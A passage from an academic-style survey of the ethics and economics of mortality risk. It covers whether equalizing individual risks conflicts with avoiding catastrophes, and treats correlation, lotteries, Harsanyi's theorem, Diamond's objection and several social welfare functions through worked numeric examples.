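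A looser version of the result, which concerns only variance, requires the transfer to leave the variance of the bystanders' total deaths unchanged. It adjusts the critical correlation for any change in how often Ann's and Bob's deaths coincide with other people's, and this adjustment can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Ann is one of fifty people on an offshore platform, where there is a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion that would kill everyone aboard, while Bob works safely on land. The employer brings Ann ashore half of the time and gives Bob a separate task with an independent risk of 1 in 200. Both now face a risk of 1 in 200, and expected deaths remain at 0.5. For Ann and Bob alone, the variance rises slightly, as in Keeney's model. For the whole group, it falls from 24.75 to 24.26, because half of the time an explosion would now kill forty-nine of the crew instead of fifty. Moving risk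 from someone in a group that could die together to someone outside it can therefore both equalize risk and help avoid catastrophes.

If a policy also changes the dependence among bystanders, no general conclusion is possible. A transfer between Ann and Bob can raise or lower the variance of their combined deaths by at most 1, however it alters their correlation. The variance of deaths among bystanders has no such limit. With a hundred bystanders who each face a 1 in 100 risk, it is zero if exactly one of them always dies, 0.99 if their risks are independent, and 99 if they all live or die together. If a reform shared risk more equally between two people but put the other hundred in the same building, the second change could affect the variance far more than the first. Someone assessing a policy for a large population therefore has to find out whose fates it links as well as whose risks it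 evens out.

Even small correlations matter in a large group. If N people each have risk p and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the death toll is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For a million people who each face an independent one-in-a-million risk, the variance is about 1. If each pair instead has a correlation of 0.001, the variance is about 1,000.

### When the planner doesn't know the dependence

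Planners can often estimate individual risks fairly well but know little about how they are linked. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an earthquake that threatens several buildings. Whether the buildings would collapse together depends on the epicentre, the soil and the alignment of the structures, all of which may be hard to estimate. Suppose there are three buildings, and the budget can make two completely safe but leaves the third certain to collapse. Spread equally, the same budget gives each building a 2/3 chance of standing. The expected number of collapses is one either way. But with equal protection the planner no longer knows the distribution of collapses, which could be anything from exactly one collapse to a 1 in 3 chance of losing all three buildings.

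Blanchet and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When two sets of individual risks have the same expected number of deaths, one is more equal than the other exactly when every fatality distribution possible under the other is also possible under it. Making risks more equal therefore increases *ambiguity*, the economists' term for not knowing the probabilities.

One direction of the proof extends the idea of swapping scenarios by having people exchange places at random before the hazard strikes, which averages their risks without affecting the number of deaths. The other direction uses the most catastrophic dependence, under which the chance of at least k deaths is the kth highest individual risk, so comparing worst cases shows which set of risks is more equal. The match is exact, unlike the one between equality and catastrophe when risks are independent. For example, independent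 risks of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 give a more catastrophic distribution than risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but neither set is more equal.

For a catastrophe-averse planner, making risks more equal lowers the worst possible expected score without raising the best. Blanchet and colleagues start with three people whose risks of death are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and gradually bring everyone to 0.5, scoring d deaths as −d². Under the least catastrophic dependence between the risks, the expected score stays at −2.5. Under the most catastrophic, it falls from −2.9 to −4.5. A planner therefore loses something by making risks equal unless they judge policies by the best case alone.

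This brings back Keeney's conflict without assuming independence, but it assumes instead that the planner cannot rule out any form of dependence. Engineers may know that two plants have no common point of failure, or that a storm cannot reach both towns. Such knowledge rules out many of the bad cases and may remove the conflict too. In the hurricane example of Gajdos and colleagues, the planner knows that at most one city will be hit, so equal protection does not make the death toll any less certain.

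### Drawing one victim by lot

The conflict disappears completely if N people face a hazard that is certain to kill exactly one of them and a fair lottery decides which. Everyone's risk is 1/N, so individual risks are equal. Exactly one person dies, so the fatality distribution has no spread at all. A comparison for a hundred people shows how this differs from other ways of arranging one expected death:

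| Arrangement | Individual risks | Correlation of each pair | Chance of two or more deaths | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 1 for one person, 0 for the rest | Undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Fair draw | 1/100 each | −1/99 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent risks | 1/100 each | 0 | 26% | 0.99 |
| Shared fate | 1/100 each | 1 | 1% (all 100 die) | 99 |

In Keeney's model, ninety-nine transfers that equalise risk turn one named person's certain death into equal, independent risks for a hundred people. If one person's death instead always spares the others, the same transfers end in a fair draw for who dies, and the distribution of the number of deaths never changes. This requires a correlation of −1/(N − 1) between any two people's risks, where N is the size of the group. In a large group that is close to zero, and for a million people it is about minus one in a million.

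Broome's objection still applies, since a score based only on deaths is the same for the fair draw and the named victim. But if a catastrophe-averse planner adds even a small separate term for equal risks, the draw ranks above all three alternatives, and the planner does not have to weigh the two aims against each other.

*Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures* (2024), a mathematical paper on how groups share losses, calls this pattern a "scapegoat allocation" because one loser bears the whole loss. Lauzier, Lin and Wang (2023), in *Pairwise counter-monotonicity*, analyse the same structure in a lottery where exactly one ticket wins, and set out when it is possible. Any set of individual risks can be linked in the most catastrophic way. But if three or more people have risks strictly between 0 and 1, their deaths can exclude one another only if those risks add up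 to at most one.

A lottery also works when expected deaths are higher. If a hundred people each face a risk of 3 in 100, the planner can draw three names instead of one. If expected deaths are 2.5, a lottery can ensure that either two or three people die, with equal probability. The least catastrophic distribution of deaths depends only on the expected number, so a planner who controls how people's risks depend on each other can always achieve it while keeping those risks equal.

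Lauzier and colleagues show that mutually exclusive deaths give the lowest total risk under any measure that penalises spread, but can give the highest under value at risk, a measure that banks use. Value at risk is the smallest loss that has no more than a chosen probability of being exceeded. Suppose ten people each have a 1 in 100 risk of death and the chosen probability is 8%. If their deaths are mutually exclusive, the chance that somebody dies is 10%, so the value at risk is one death. If they all live or die together, the chance of any death is only 1%, so the value at risk is zero, even though that 1% would kill all ten. A regulator who looked only at how often accidents happen would make the same mistake of rating the shared fate as safer.

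Few hazards work like a lottery with a fixed number of losers. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, observes that real risks without positive correlation are typically independent. The fair draw is most realistic when one person has to do a dangerous job, such as closing a valve in a flooding plant, and the workers draw lots for it. If the job kills with probability q, each of the N workers has a risk of q/N, and at most one can die.

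Bovens also shows that the draw does badly on equal outcomes. In an example about contaminated food, three people face one of three hazards: a 1 in 3 chance of an outbreak that kills them all, a draw that always kills one of them at random, or a danger that always kills the same fixed person. A policy analyst who cares only about avoiding catastrophes ranks the draw joint first with the fixed victim, and one who cares only about equal prospects ranks it joint first with the outbreak. But an analyst who cares only about equal outcomes ranks the outbreak first, because all three people are sure to share the same fate, and the draw joint last with the fixed victim, because one person always dies while the other two live.

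## Equal chances, equal outcomes and Harsanyi's theorem

Two people and one fair coin are enough to separate the aims that conflicted in the contaminated-food example. Each of these prospects for Ann and Bob has one expected death:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Ann's risk | Bob's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both live | Both die | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | Only Ann dies | Only Bob dies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
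| C | Only Ann dies | Only Ann dies | 1 | 0 |

A is the "shared fate" of the earlier tables and C is "Ann alone", while B draws one victim by lot.

As with the contaminated food, a planner who wants equal chances prefers A and B to C, one who wants equal outcomes prefers A to B and C, and one who is averse to catastrophe prefers B and C to A. Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, derives the same three rankings from a formula that lets a planner weight each concern separately.

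Equal chances and equal outcomes are therefore separate demands. Equal chances are compatible with catastrophe aversion, as in B, but equal outcomes require deaths to cluster. If d people out of n die, there are d(n − d) unequal pairs, in which one person lives and the other dies. The expected number of unequal pairs is n times the expected deaths, minus the average of d². With expected deaths held constant, this number falls as the variance of the death toll rises, so by this measure any change that makes deaths more catastrophic also makes outcomes more equal. For a hundred people and one expected death, there are 99 unequal pairs if exactly one person dies, about 98 on average if the risks are independent, and none if everyone shares the same fate.

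One reason to want equal outcomes is to avoid envy. Bovens quotes an example about a mother who cannot give her two children equal shares for certain, and would rather they both win or both lose than toss a coin for a single prize. When the prize is survival, the obvious counterpart of envy is grief or loneliness, which Bovens counts as part of the survivor's own well-being. If neither doctor would miss the other, it is hard to say who benefits from their living or dying together.

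### What Harsanyi's theorem implies for counting deaths

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that limits how a planner can combine these aims. The theorem assumes that people judge policies by their own expected well-being, which is the average of their well-being across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Like Keeney's proof, it assumes that the planner maximises an expected social score. It also assumes that the planner respects the *ex ante Pareto principle*, under which one policy is better than another if it gives every person higher expected well-being, and the two are equally good if each person's expected well-being is the same under both.

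Under these conditions, the social score must be a weighted sum of individual well-being. If the planner treats everyone alike, the weights are equal, and the planner is in effect a utilitarian who ranks outcomes by total well-being. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) notes that Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete. Others have since supplied rigorous proofs.

Let well-being be 1 for someone who lives and 0 for someone who dies. Total well-being is then the number of survivors, so every death lowers the score by the same amount. Prospects A and B are enough to prove this. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of survival in both, so the ex ante Pareto principle makes the two prospects equally good. The expected score is ½u(0) + ½u(2) for A and u(1) for B. Setting these equal gives:

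u(0) − u(1) = u(1) − u(2)

The second death must therefore be exactly as bad as the first. In a larger group, suppose that k people besides Ann and Bob are certain to die and the rest are certain to live. The same comparison between Ann and Bob then shows that death number k + 2 is as bad as death number k + 1. Since k can be any number from zero to the total number of other people, u must be a straight line.

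The argument doesn't depend on treating people as interchangeable. If Ann's death is worse than Bob's, comparing A with B still shows that the loss from both dying together equals the sum of the losses from each dying alone.

Catastrophe aversion and Keeney's convex function both violate the ex ante Pareto principle, because each ranks one of A and B above the other although each doctor's risk is 0.5 in both. A planner who follows either can choose an option that is much riskier for both doctors. With the concave score −d², B scores −1 and a shared hazard that kills both with probability r scores −4r, so the planner prefers B whenever r is above 1/4. If r is 0.3, both doctors would choose the shared hazard, but the planner would overrule them and raise each one's risk to 0.5. With the convex score −√d, A scores about −0.71, and a lottery that kills one doctor, chosen at random, with probability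 0.8 scores −0.8. The planner would choose A, although each doctor's risk is 0.5 in A and only 0.4 in the lottery.

The principle covers everyone whose well-being is at stake, including people who are not in danger themselves. Suppose that each of a thousand villagers would lose 0.001 of well-being if the village had no doctor. A then lowers their total well-being by 0.5 on average, the equivalent of half a life, while B does not lower it, so a utilitarian would choose B. For a couple like the parents in Schelling's family, grief has the opposite effect. If bereavement lowers a survivor's well-being from 1 to 0.8, each partner expects 0.5 in A but only 0.4 in B, so A is better by the Pareto principle alone.

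A planner can thus care about clustered deaths because of their effects on particular people and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem rules out a further penalty, or a discount, for the number of deaths as such. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, suggests that catastrophe avoidance may appeal to people only because they imagine a disaster that endangers later generations. If so, the planner should include those generations' well-being in the sum and doesn't need a curved function.

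Some philosophers and economists think that a planner should be more cautious with other people's lives than those people would be themselves. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) points out that Harsanyi's conditions rule this out, because they require society to have the same attitude to risk as its members. Harsanyi argued in 1975 that anyone who acts for others must meet "higher standards of rationality" and so must follow expected utility theory. The economist Amartya Sen replied that higher standards need not include that theory's central axiom. Bovens defends extra caution, arguing that decent people find it harder to get over losing a gamble they took on someone else's behalf. But caution about each person's gamble does not support catastrophe aversion, because Ann and Bob each face the same gamble in A as in B. Such caution would favour C, where nobody's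 fate is uncertain.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem holds only if everyone accepts the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a planner can satisfy ex ante and ex post criteria together under risk, when the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty. Suppose that one of two valves is about to fail. One would kill Ann and the other would kill Bob, and each doctor is 90% sure that the other doctor is in danger. Both would prefer this hazard to a shared 1 in 5 risk of death, even though it is certain to kill one of them. Their agreement rests on beliefs that cannot both be right, so a planner has little reason to follow it. The Pareto argument against catastrophe aversion is therefore much weaker when people disagree about how likely a disaster is.

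### Diamond's objection

The theorem also implies that B and C are equally good, provided Ann's death and Bob's are equally bad. Diamond objected to this in 1967 with the example of a government that has one indivisible good and two identical people who want it. Suppose the good is one dose of an antidote that both doctors need. The planner can give it to Bob, as in C, or toss a coin to give both doctors a chance, as in B.

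Diamond rejected the *sure-thing principle*, an assumption on which expected utility theory depends. According to this principle, if two policies lead to the same result in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. Suppose that Ann will die if the coin lands tails, and the planner must decide who dies on heads. A planner who wants a fair draw will choose Bob. If Bob will die on tails instead, the planner must choose Ann for heads to keep the draw fair. The preference about heads has reversed, although only the result on tails has changed. Diamond accepted the principle for individuals but not for society, which "is also interested in the process of choice".

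An American judge took a similar view in a case that Epstein and Segal cite, the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, since nothing else puts people with equal rights on an equal footing or guards against partiality. The first reason is Diamond's, but a utilitarian could accept the second, because a crew that must draw lots cannot favour its friends.

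A planner who agrees with Diamond can keep the ex ante Pareto principle and give up expected social utility. Epstein and Segal replace expected social utility with two conditions. The first, which contradicts expected utility theory, requires a fair coin toss between two equally good policies to be better than either policy if people disagree about which they prefer. The second, which is weaker than the sure-thing principle, requires a biased coin toss between two equally good policies to be just as good whichever policy the coin favors. Together with the theorem's other conditions, these make the social score a quadratic function of people's expected well-being. One such function is the product of the two doctors' chances of survival, which is 1/4 for both A and B and zero for C.

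This planner favours equal chances but is still indifferent between A and B, so Diamond's objection does not support catastrophe aversion. The planner in a model from *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also favours the coin toss, but does so because it must either choose at random or violate one of the model's ethical conditions.

Fleurbaey argues that giving up expected social utility is a serious loss, because the planner may then judge a change harmless while knowing that its result will be bad. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will benefit either the high latitudes or the low latitudes and harm the other region. Suppose that each region now has a well-being of 4, and that afterwards one will have 7 and the other 1. If each region is equally likely to gain, both still expect 4, so the product of their expected well-beings stays at 16. But the product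 of their actual well-beings will be 7, whichever region gains.

### Must the coin be tossed again?

Critics also charged Diamond's planner with *time inconsistency*, meaning that the planner would want to abandon a plan that had seemed best at the start. Suppose Ann wins the coin toss and is due to get the antidote. Her chance of survival is now 1 and Bob's is zero, so the product is zero. Another toss would bring it back to 1/4, so the planner would toss again after every result, and neither doctor would ever get the antidote.

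Epstein and Segal answer that the planner should continue to count the even chance Bob has already had, rather than start afresh after each toss. A plan to stop after one toss gives each doctor an overall survival chance of 1/2 and scores 1/4. A plan to toss again only if Ann wins gives her a chance of 1/4 and Bob 3/4, which scores 3/16, so the planner stops after one toss.

In their own example, a planner has one unit of health, worth 10 to whoever receives it, and two units of money to divide between two people. The first unit of money is worth 2 to a person and the second is worth 1. If the planner maximizes the product of the two people's expected well-being, the best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, for a product of 24. A planner who started afresh would now give all the money to the loser,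 since 10 × 3 is 30. But if the planner still counts what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, keeping to the plan gives 7 × 7, or 49, and changing it gives 6 × 7.5, or 45.

The reply makes Diamond's planner consistent, but it also lets the right choice depend on what could have happened but did not. Two planners with the same patients and a single dose each may have to act differently because only one has already tossed a coin. Many economists reject this on principle, but it fits the ordinary view that people who agree to a fair draw should accept the result.

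Harsanyi also asked in 1975 why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". People already owe their health and talents to chance, so another draw might seem pointless. Epstein and Segal agree that a second draw may add nothing if nature has already made a fair one. But their model does not specify the point from which to start counting luck. If Ann happened to be on shift when a gas leak began, one planner might treat that as the result of a fair lottery, and another as bad luck that a new draw should correct.

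### Counting unfairness as a harm

Broome proposed in 1984 to count unfairness as a loss of well-being instead of changing the theory. If Ann dies without having had a chance of the antidote, she suffers an unfairness as well as death. If this unfairness lowers her well-being from 0 to −0.2, total well-being is 1 in B and 0.8 in C, so a utilitarian prefers the coin toss and still satisfies every condition of Harsanyi's theorem. The sure-thing argument no longer rules out this preference, because dying after a fair draw and dying without one are now different outcomes. There is also no reason to toss again, since the loser has already had a chance.

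Fleurbaey accepts that well-being can include this kind of fairness, because having had a chance is a fact about the person. If (Ann dies, Bob lives) is better after a lottery than without one, then well-being figures that are the same in both cases leave out something relevant. But if fairness is included, the social score no longer depends only on the number of deaths, contrary to Keeney's assumption, and the planner has to decide how much weight to give the unfairness.

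A planner could try to defend catastrophe aversion in the same way, by counting an extra harm to everyone who dies in a large accident. If dying together lowered each doctor's well-being to −0.2, A would score 0.8 on average and B would score 1. This extra harm is harder to justify than the harm in C. Ann has a complaint if nobody gives her a chance, but it isn't clear why her death should be worse for her because Bob dies too. If planners could describe any effect they disliked as a harm to someone, the Pareto principle would no longer rule anything out.

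### When people can only live or die

Harsanyi's theorem covers every prospect, but a planner may face a more limited set of choices. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, found that when each person either lives or dies, a planner has more ways to satisfy both ex ante and ex post aims than in the general case. They start with two people whose risks are independent, which excludes both A and B.

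With independent risks, the two individual risks determine the whole fatality distribution. Two policies that give Ann and Bob the same risks must therefore have the same expected score, whatever the shape of u. If Ann's risk rises by a small amount ε, the expected score changes by:

−ε × [(1 − p₂)(u(0) − u(1)) + p₂(u(1) − u(2))]

The bracket is an average of the losses from the first and second deaths, weighted by Bob's chances of living and dying. It is positive as long as each death makes things worse, so any increase in either person's risk lowers the score. Concave and convex functions therefore both respect the ex ante Pareto principle here, and Keeney's planner violates it only when the options include dependent risks.

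Some ex ante and ex post rules even become identical when risks are independent, because the product of the two survival chances is then the probability that nobody dies. A planner who multiplies survival chances to favour equal risks therefore makes the same choices as one who scores an outcome 1 if everyone lives and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, equalising risks of 0.5 and 0.25 raises both scores from 0.375 to about 0.391. In A and B, where the risks are not independent, the product is 1/4 each time, but the chance that nobody dies is 1/2 in A and zero in B.

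The agreement depends on each person having only two possible outcomes, because a survival chance then describes a person's whole prospect. Suppose people can also survive with an injury that halves their well-being. Ann and Bob might both be certain to have this injury, or each might independently have an even chance of death or full health. Everyone's expected well-being is 1/2 in both cases. But if a planner applies the score −d² to the total loss of well-being, the injuries score −1 and the independent risks score −1.5. The curved function therefore breaks the Pareto principle even though the risks are independent.

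Bovens and Fleurbaey also study how planners with different aims should allocate reductions in risk. Suppose that Ann's risk of death is 0.5, Bob's is 0.25, and the budget can lower either one by 0.1. The expected value of the catastrophe-averse score −d², where d is the number of deaths, rises by 0.15 if the planner helps Ann and by 0.2 if the planner helps Bob, who is already safer. Helping Bob does more to prevent a double death because Ann is more likely to die. It lowers the chance that both die from 12.5% to 7.5%, while helping Ann lowers it only to 10%. The expected value of the convex score −√d rises more if the planner helps Ann, by about 0.085 compared with 0.071 for Bob. Both choices respect the ex ante Pareto principle, which does not determine which of them to help.

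Their results extend to larger groups and to dependent risks. For two people, the same freedom exists whenever a fixed rule links the individual risks to the chance of a double death, for example if the safer person dies only when the other does. That freedom disappears if a policy can change how the risks depend on each other without changing either person's risk, because the planner then has to choose between A and B again.

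## How social welfare functions rank clustered deaths

A *social welfare function* is a formula that ranks policies by combining the well-being of individuals. Harsanyi's conditions allow only a weighted sum of well-being, so economists who want to give more weight to equality or to catastrophes must drop one of the conditions. Their formulas rank prospects A, B and C differently. The two doctors live or die together in A, a coin picks one of them to die in B, and Ann is certain to die in C. Well-being is again 1 for someone who lives and 0 for someone who dies.

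### Six functions

The *utilitarian* function adds up everyone's expected well-being. In each of A, B and C, the doctors' chances of survival add up to 1, so a utilitarian ranks all three equally.

*Prioritarians* give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. They do this with a concave function φ, such as the square root. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 0.25 then adds as much to the score as raising it from 0.25 to 1. An *ex ante* prioritarian applies φ to each person's expected well-being, which favours people with poor prospects:

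φ(E[w₁]) + φ(E[w₂]) + … + φ(E[wₙ])

Here w₁ is the first person's well-being, and E is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With the square root, A and B score 2√0.5, or about 1.41, and C scores 1.

An *ex post* prioritarian applies φ to the well-being that people actually end up with, which favours those who end badly off:

E[φ(w₁) + φ(w₂) + … + φ(wₙ)]

Each survivor adds √1 to this sum and each victim adds √0, so the score equals the expected number of survivors, which is 1 in every case.

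A *transformed* ex post function applies a second function, h, to the average in each outcome before weighting by probability:

E[h((φ(w₁) + φ(w₂) + … + φ(wₙ))/n)]

When each person either lives or dies, the inner average is the share who survive. A therefore scores ½h(1) + ½h(0), while B and C score h(½). A ranks below B and C if h is concave and above them if h is convex.

Fleurbaey's *expected equally distributed equivalent* uses the inverse of φ as h, which is convex because φ is concave. The equally distributed equivalent of an outcome is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. When φ is the square root, the planner finds this level by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. For one survivor and one death, the average of √1 and √0 is 0.5, so the equivalent is 0.5² = 0.25. A scores 0.5, and B and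 C each score 0.25.

The economists Bommier and Zuber proposed a multiplicative function in 2008, which Rheinberger and Treich apply to the same three prospects:

E[1 − (1 − εw₁)(1 − εw₂)…(1 − εwₙ)]/ε

The number ε sets the planner's attitude to catastrophe and must keep every bracket positive. If ε is ½, the first survivor adds 1 to the score and the second adds only ½, so losing the last survivor lowers the score most. If ε is −1, the first survivor adds 1 and the second adds 2. For life-or-death outcomes, these versions rank policies the same way as, respectively, −2^d and the score that halves with each death, both from Keeney's setting.

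| Function | A: shared fate | B: victim drawn by lot | C: Ann alone | Attitude to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Ex ante prioritarian, φ = √w | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | Neutral |
| Ex post prioritarian, φ = √w | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Transformed, h = √x | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Averse |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent, φ = √w | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Accepting |
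| Multiplicative, ε = ½ | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Averse |
| Multiplicative, ε = −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Accepting |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Only the ex ante prioritarian function ranks B above C. The ex post functions cannot, because the score they give an outcome depends on what happens in it and not on what might have happened instead. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) call this assumption consequentialism.

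### Why separate sums ignore clustering

The utilitarian function and both prioritarian functions calculate a number for each person from that person's own prospects, then add up the numbers. Ann and Bob each face a risk of ½ in both A and B, so their numbers and the total do not change, whatever the shape of φ.

Rheinberger and Treich write that the best-known models of the costs of climate change, such as DICE and PAGE, are also catastrophe neutral, because climate policy evaluation typically uses a utilitarian function. They also consider a planner who decides how much to spend to limit the damage from a hazard. A utilitarian planner considers only the expected number of victims. A planner with a concave h spends more than the utilitarian, and one with a convex h spends less. But a catastrophe-averse planner does not always spend more when the same expected harm becomes more clustered,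 because the response also depends on how quickly the curve of h flattens.

The sums have a property called *separability*, which means that people who are unaffected by a choice do not influence it. Bob dies on tails in both A and B, so the choice affects only Ann, who dies on tails in A and on heads in B. Her prospects are equally good either way because the coin is fair, so separability requires the planner to be indifferent between A and B. A planner who prefers B wants Ann to survive on tails because Bob dies then, and one who prefers A wants her to survive on heads because he lives then, so either preference violates separability by letting Bob's fate influence the choice.

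Rheinberger and Treich note that many scholars are reluctant to give up separability, because without it a decision about one group would depend on how well off everyone else is. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) uses a separability condition, "prospect independence of the unconcerned", as a foundation for ex post prioritarianism.

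Under the multiplicative function, people unaffected by a policy influence its ranking less often than it may seem. If Bob's well-being is certain, his factor in the product is the same positive number in every outcome, so it cannot change the ranking of policies that affect only Ann. The same is true if Bob is at risk but his fate is independent of hers. He influences the ranking only if their fates are linked, and a planner who worries about clustering would want him to count in that case.

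With a positive ε, however, the function also discounts the future. Suppose each generation is one person with well-being w, and humanity has a probability λ of dying out after each generation. The weight on a generation's well-being is then multiplied by (1 − λ)(1 − εw) from one generation to the next. If λ is one in a million and εw is 0.1, the weight falls by about 10% per generation, and almost none of that comes from the risk of extinction. The rest arises because later generations exist only in futures where many others have already lived, and the function gives less weight to further gains in those futures.

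### Fleurbaey's theorem

Fleurbaey wanted a function that could favour equality without sharing two faults of the prioritarian functions. A fourth prospect, D, shows both faults. In D, the two doctors are certain to survive with an injury that leaves each with a well-being of 0.4.

The ex ante prioritarian prefers B, which scores 1.41, to D, which scores 2√0.4, or 1.26. But B always leaves one doctor healthy and the other dead, and the same planner scores that result at only 1 once it has happened, so the planner chooses B knowing that it will turn out worse than D.

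The ex post prioritarian prefers D to A, scoring them 1.26 and 1, although each doctor's expected well-being is 0.5 in A and only 0.4 in D. The doctors always end up equally well off in both prospects, so concern for the worse off is no reason to overrule their preference for A.

Fleurbaey's axioms rule out both faults:

- *Dominance*: if one policy gives a better result than another whatever happens, it is the better policy. A weaker version says the same with "at least as good" in place of "better".
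- *Pareto for equal risk*: suppose that, under each of two policies, everyone is sure to end up with the same well-being as everyone else. If everyone's expected well-being is higher under one policy, that policy is better.
- *Pareto for no risk*: if two policies have certain results and everyone is better off under one, that policy is better.

Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an omniscient adviser who shares the planner's values. If the adviser would recommend the same policy whatever the facts turned out to be, the planner can adopt that policy without consulting the adviser.

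Together the axioms require the planner to rank policies by the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent. Pareto for no risk ensures that every outcome has such an equivalent, which is an equal distribution that is just as good. By dominance, the planner can replace each possible outcome of a policy with its equivalent without making the policy better or worse. Everyone then shares the same fate in every outcome, so Pareto for equal risk ranks the policy with the higher expected level first. The averaging therefore comes from Pareto for equal risk, not from an assumption that society should maximise an expected score.

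The utilitarian function satisfies all three axioms, with average well-being as the equivalent. A planner who cares about equality can satisfy them too, but must then accept catastrophes. Pareto for equal risk fixes the score of A at 0.5, halfway between everyone living and everyone dying. The score of B is the equivalent of one life and one death. An inequality-averse planner would give up some average well-being to make the doctors equal, so they put this equivalent below 0.5 and prefer A. Under these axioms, a catastrophe-averse planner, who prefers B, must put the equivalent above 0.5 and so prefer the unequal outcome of one life and one death to two people at 0.5 each.

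With the square root, the equivalent for d deaths among n people is (1 − d/n)². In a group of a hundred, the first death lowers it by 0.0199 and the last by 0.0001. To prevent one certain death, a planner with this function would accept up to a 1.99% chance that all hundred people die, even though at that limit the expected number of deaths rises from 1 to 1.99.

Fleurbaey uses the function to calculate the value of preventing three hazards with the same expected deaths. For the two doctors and the square root, eliminating a hazard that always kills one of them is worth 0.75, compared with 0.625 for independent risks of ½ and 0.5 for a shared risk of ½. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill is less acceptable than one that may well kill nobody, and points out that the shared risk has the lowest chance of causing any death.

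Planners who use other functions that satisfy the axioms also accept catastrophes. An *ex post generalised Gini* function lists people from worst off to best off in each outcome and gives each place a smaller weight than the one before. With weights of ¾ and ¼ for the doctors, A again scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25. This function has the advantage of following people's own expected well-being when their order is the same in every outcome. But each further death removes a smaller weight than the last, so the planner still prefers deaths to come together. In the extreme case, called *leximin*, the planner looks at the worst-off place first and considers the others only to break ties. This planner would accept a 99% chance that everyone dies to avoid one certain death.

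Like any function that ranks A above B, an inequality-averse equivalent violates the full ex ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey replies that the full principle gives too much weight to preferences that people hold only because they don't know what will happen. Suppose the alternative to B is an injury that is certain to leave each doctor at 0.5. Before the coin is tossed, both doctors are indifferent, but the one who will die under B would strongly prefer the injury if they knew the outcome. The planner doesn't know which doctor that is, but knows that B will leave one alive and the other dead, which is all an impartial planner needs to know to judge the result.

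### People who face no risk

That reply doesn't work when one person takes a risk alone. Suppose Ann has an injury that leaves her well-being at 0.4, and an operation would give her an even chance of full recovery or death. She wants the operation because it would raise her expected well-being to 0.5. Bob's well-being is the same whatever she does. If Bob is dead, a planner using the square-root equivalent favours the operation (the expected value is 0.125 with it and 0.1 without). If Bob is in full health, the planner opposes it (0.625 with it and 0.67 without), because a failed operation would leave Ann far worse off than Bob.

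Fleurbaey concedes that this is a serious difficulty. The planner learns almost nothing from Bob's presence about how Ann's operation will end, so it is hard to see why his presence should affect the decision. In practice, the only people who face no risk are those who have already died, and it seems odd that a decision about future risks should depend on how well they lived. The planner could leave past generations out, but the ranking would then depend on when the planner made it.

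Fleurbaey also proves that the difficulty affects any inequality-averse function that satisfies dominance. Suppose the planner extends Pareto for equal risk to cases in which only part of the population shares a risk, while everyone else's well-being is certain and unchanged. Three policies then lead to a contradiction:

| Policy | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
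| Ann gambles alone | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.04, 0.50 | Ann 0.51, Bob 0.50 |
| No gamble | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 each |
| Shared gamble | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.49 each |

The extended principle ranks Ann's gamble above no gamble, because only her prospects change and they improve. It ranks no gamble above the shared gamble, because both people have higher expected well-being without the shared gamble. Together, these rankings put Ann's gamble above the shared one. But with the square root, the equivalent of Ann's gamble is 0.72 on heads and 0.21 on tails, compared with 0.74 and 0.24 for the shared gamble. The shared gamble gives a better result whichever way the coin lands, so dominance ranks it above Ann's. A similar example exists for any degree of inequality aversion. A planner who keeps both dominance and the extended principle has to use a weighted sum of expected well-being,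 which is catastrophe neutral.

Fleurbaey thinks this drawback is tolerable, partly because the generalised Gini functions limit it. With weights of ¾ and ¼, the planner approves Ann's operation if Bob is dead or in full health, and opposes it if he is at 0.5, where she could end up either above or below him. Applied to generations, this means people may take any risk that is good for them as long as even bad luck would leave them better off than their ancestors. They have to be more careful only if they might fall below that level, a restriction Fleurbaey compares to popular principles of sustainability. Fleurbaey adds that a planner who regrets the inequality that risk-taking causes may still decide that forbidding the risks would be worse. These replies make the result easier to accept for generations than for patients, since the planner's approval of Ann's operation still depends on Bob's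 health, which the operation doesn't affect.

In *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) show that a social welfare function can ignore the dead and keep the equally distributed equivalent only if it is utilitarian or has a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual well-being stays within certain limits. One such function adds 1 to each doctor's well-being, takes the square root of the product and subtracts 1. It favours Ann's operation whatever Bob's health. But it still scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.41, so an inequality-averse planner accepts catastrophes even when ignoring the dead.

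### Cost-benefit analysis and the two aims

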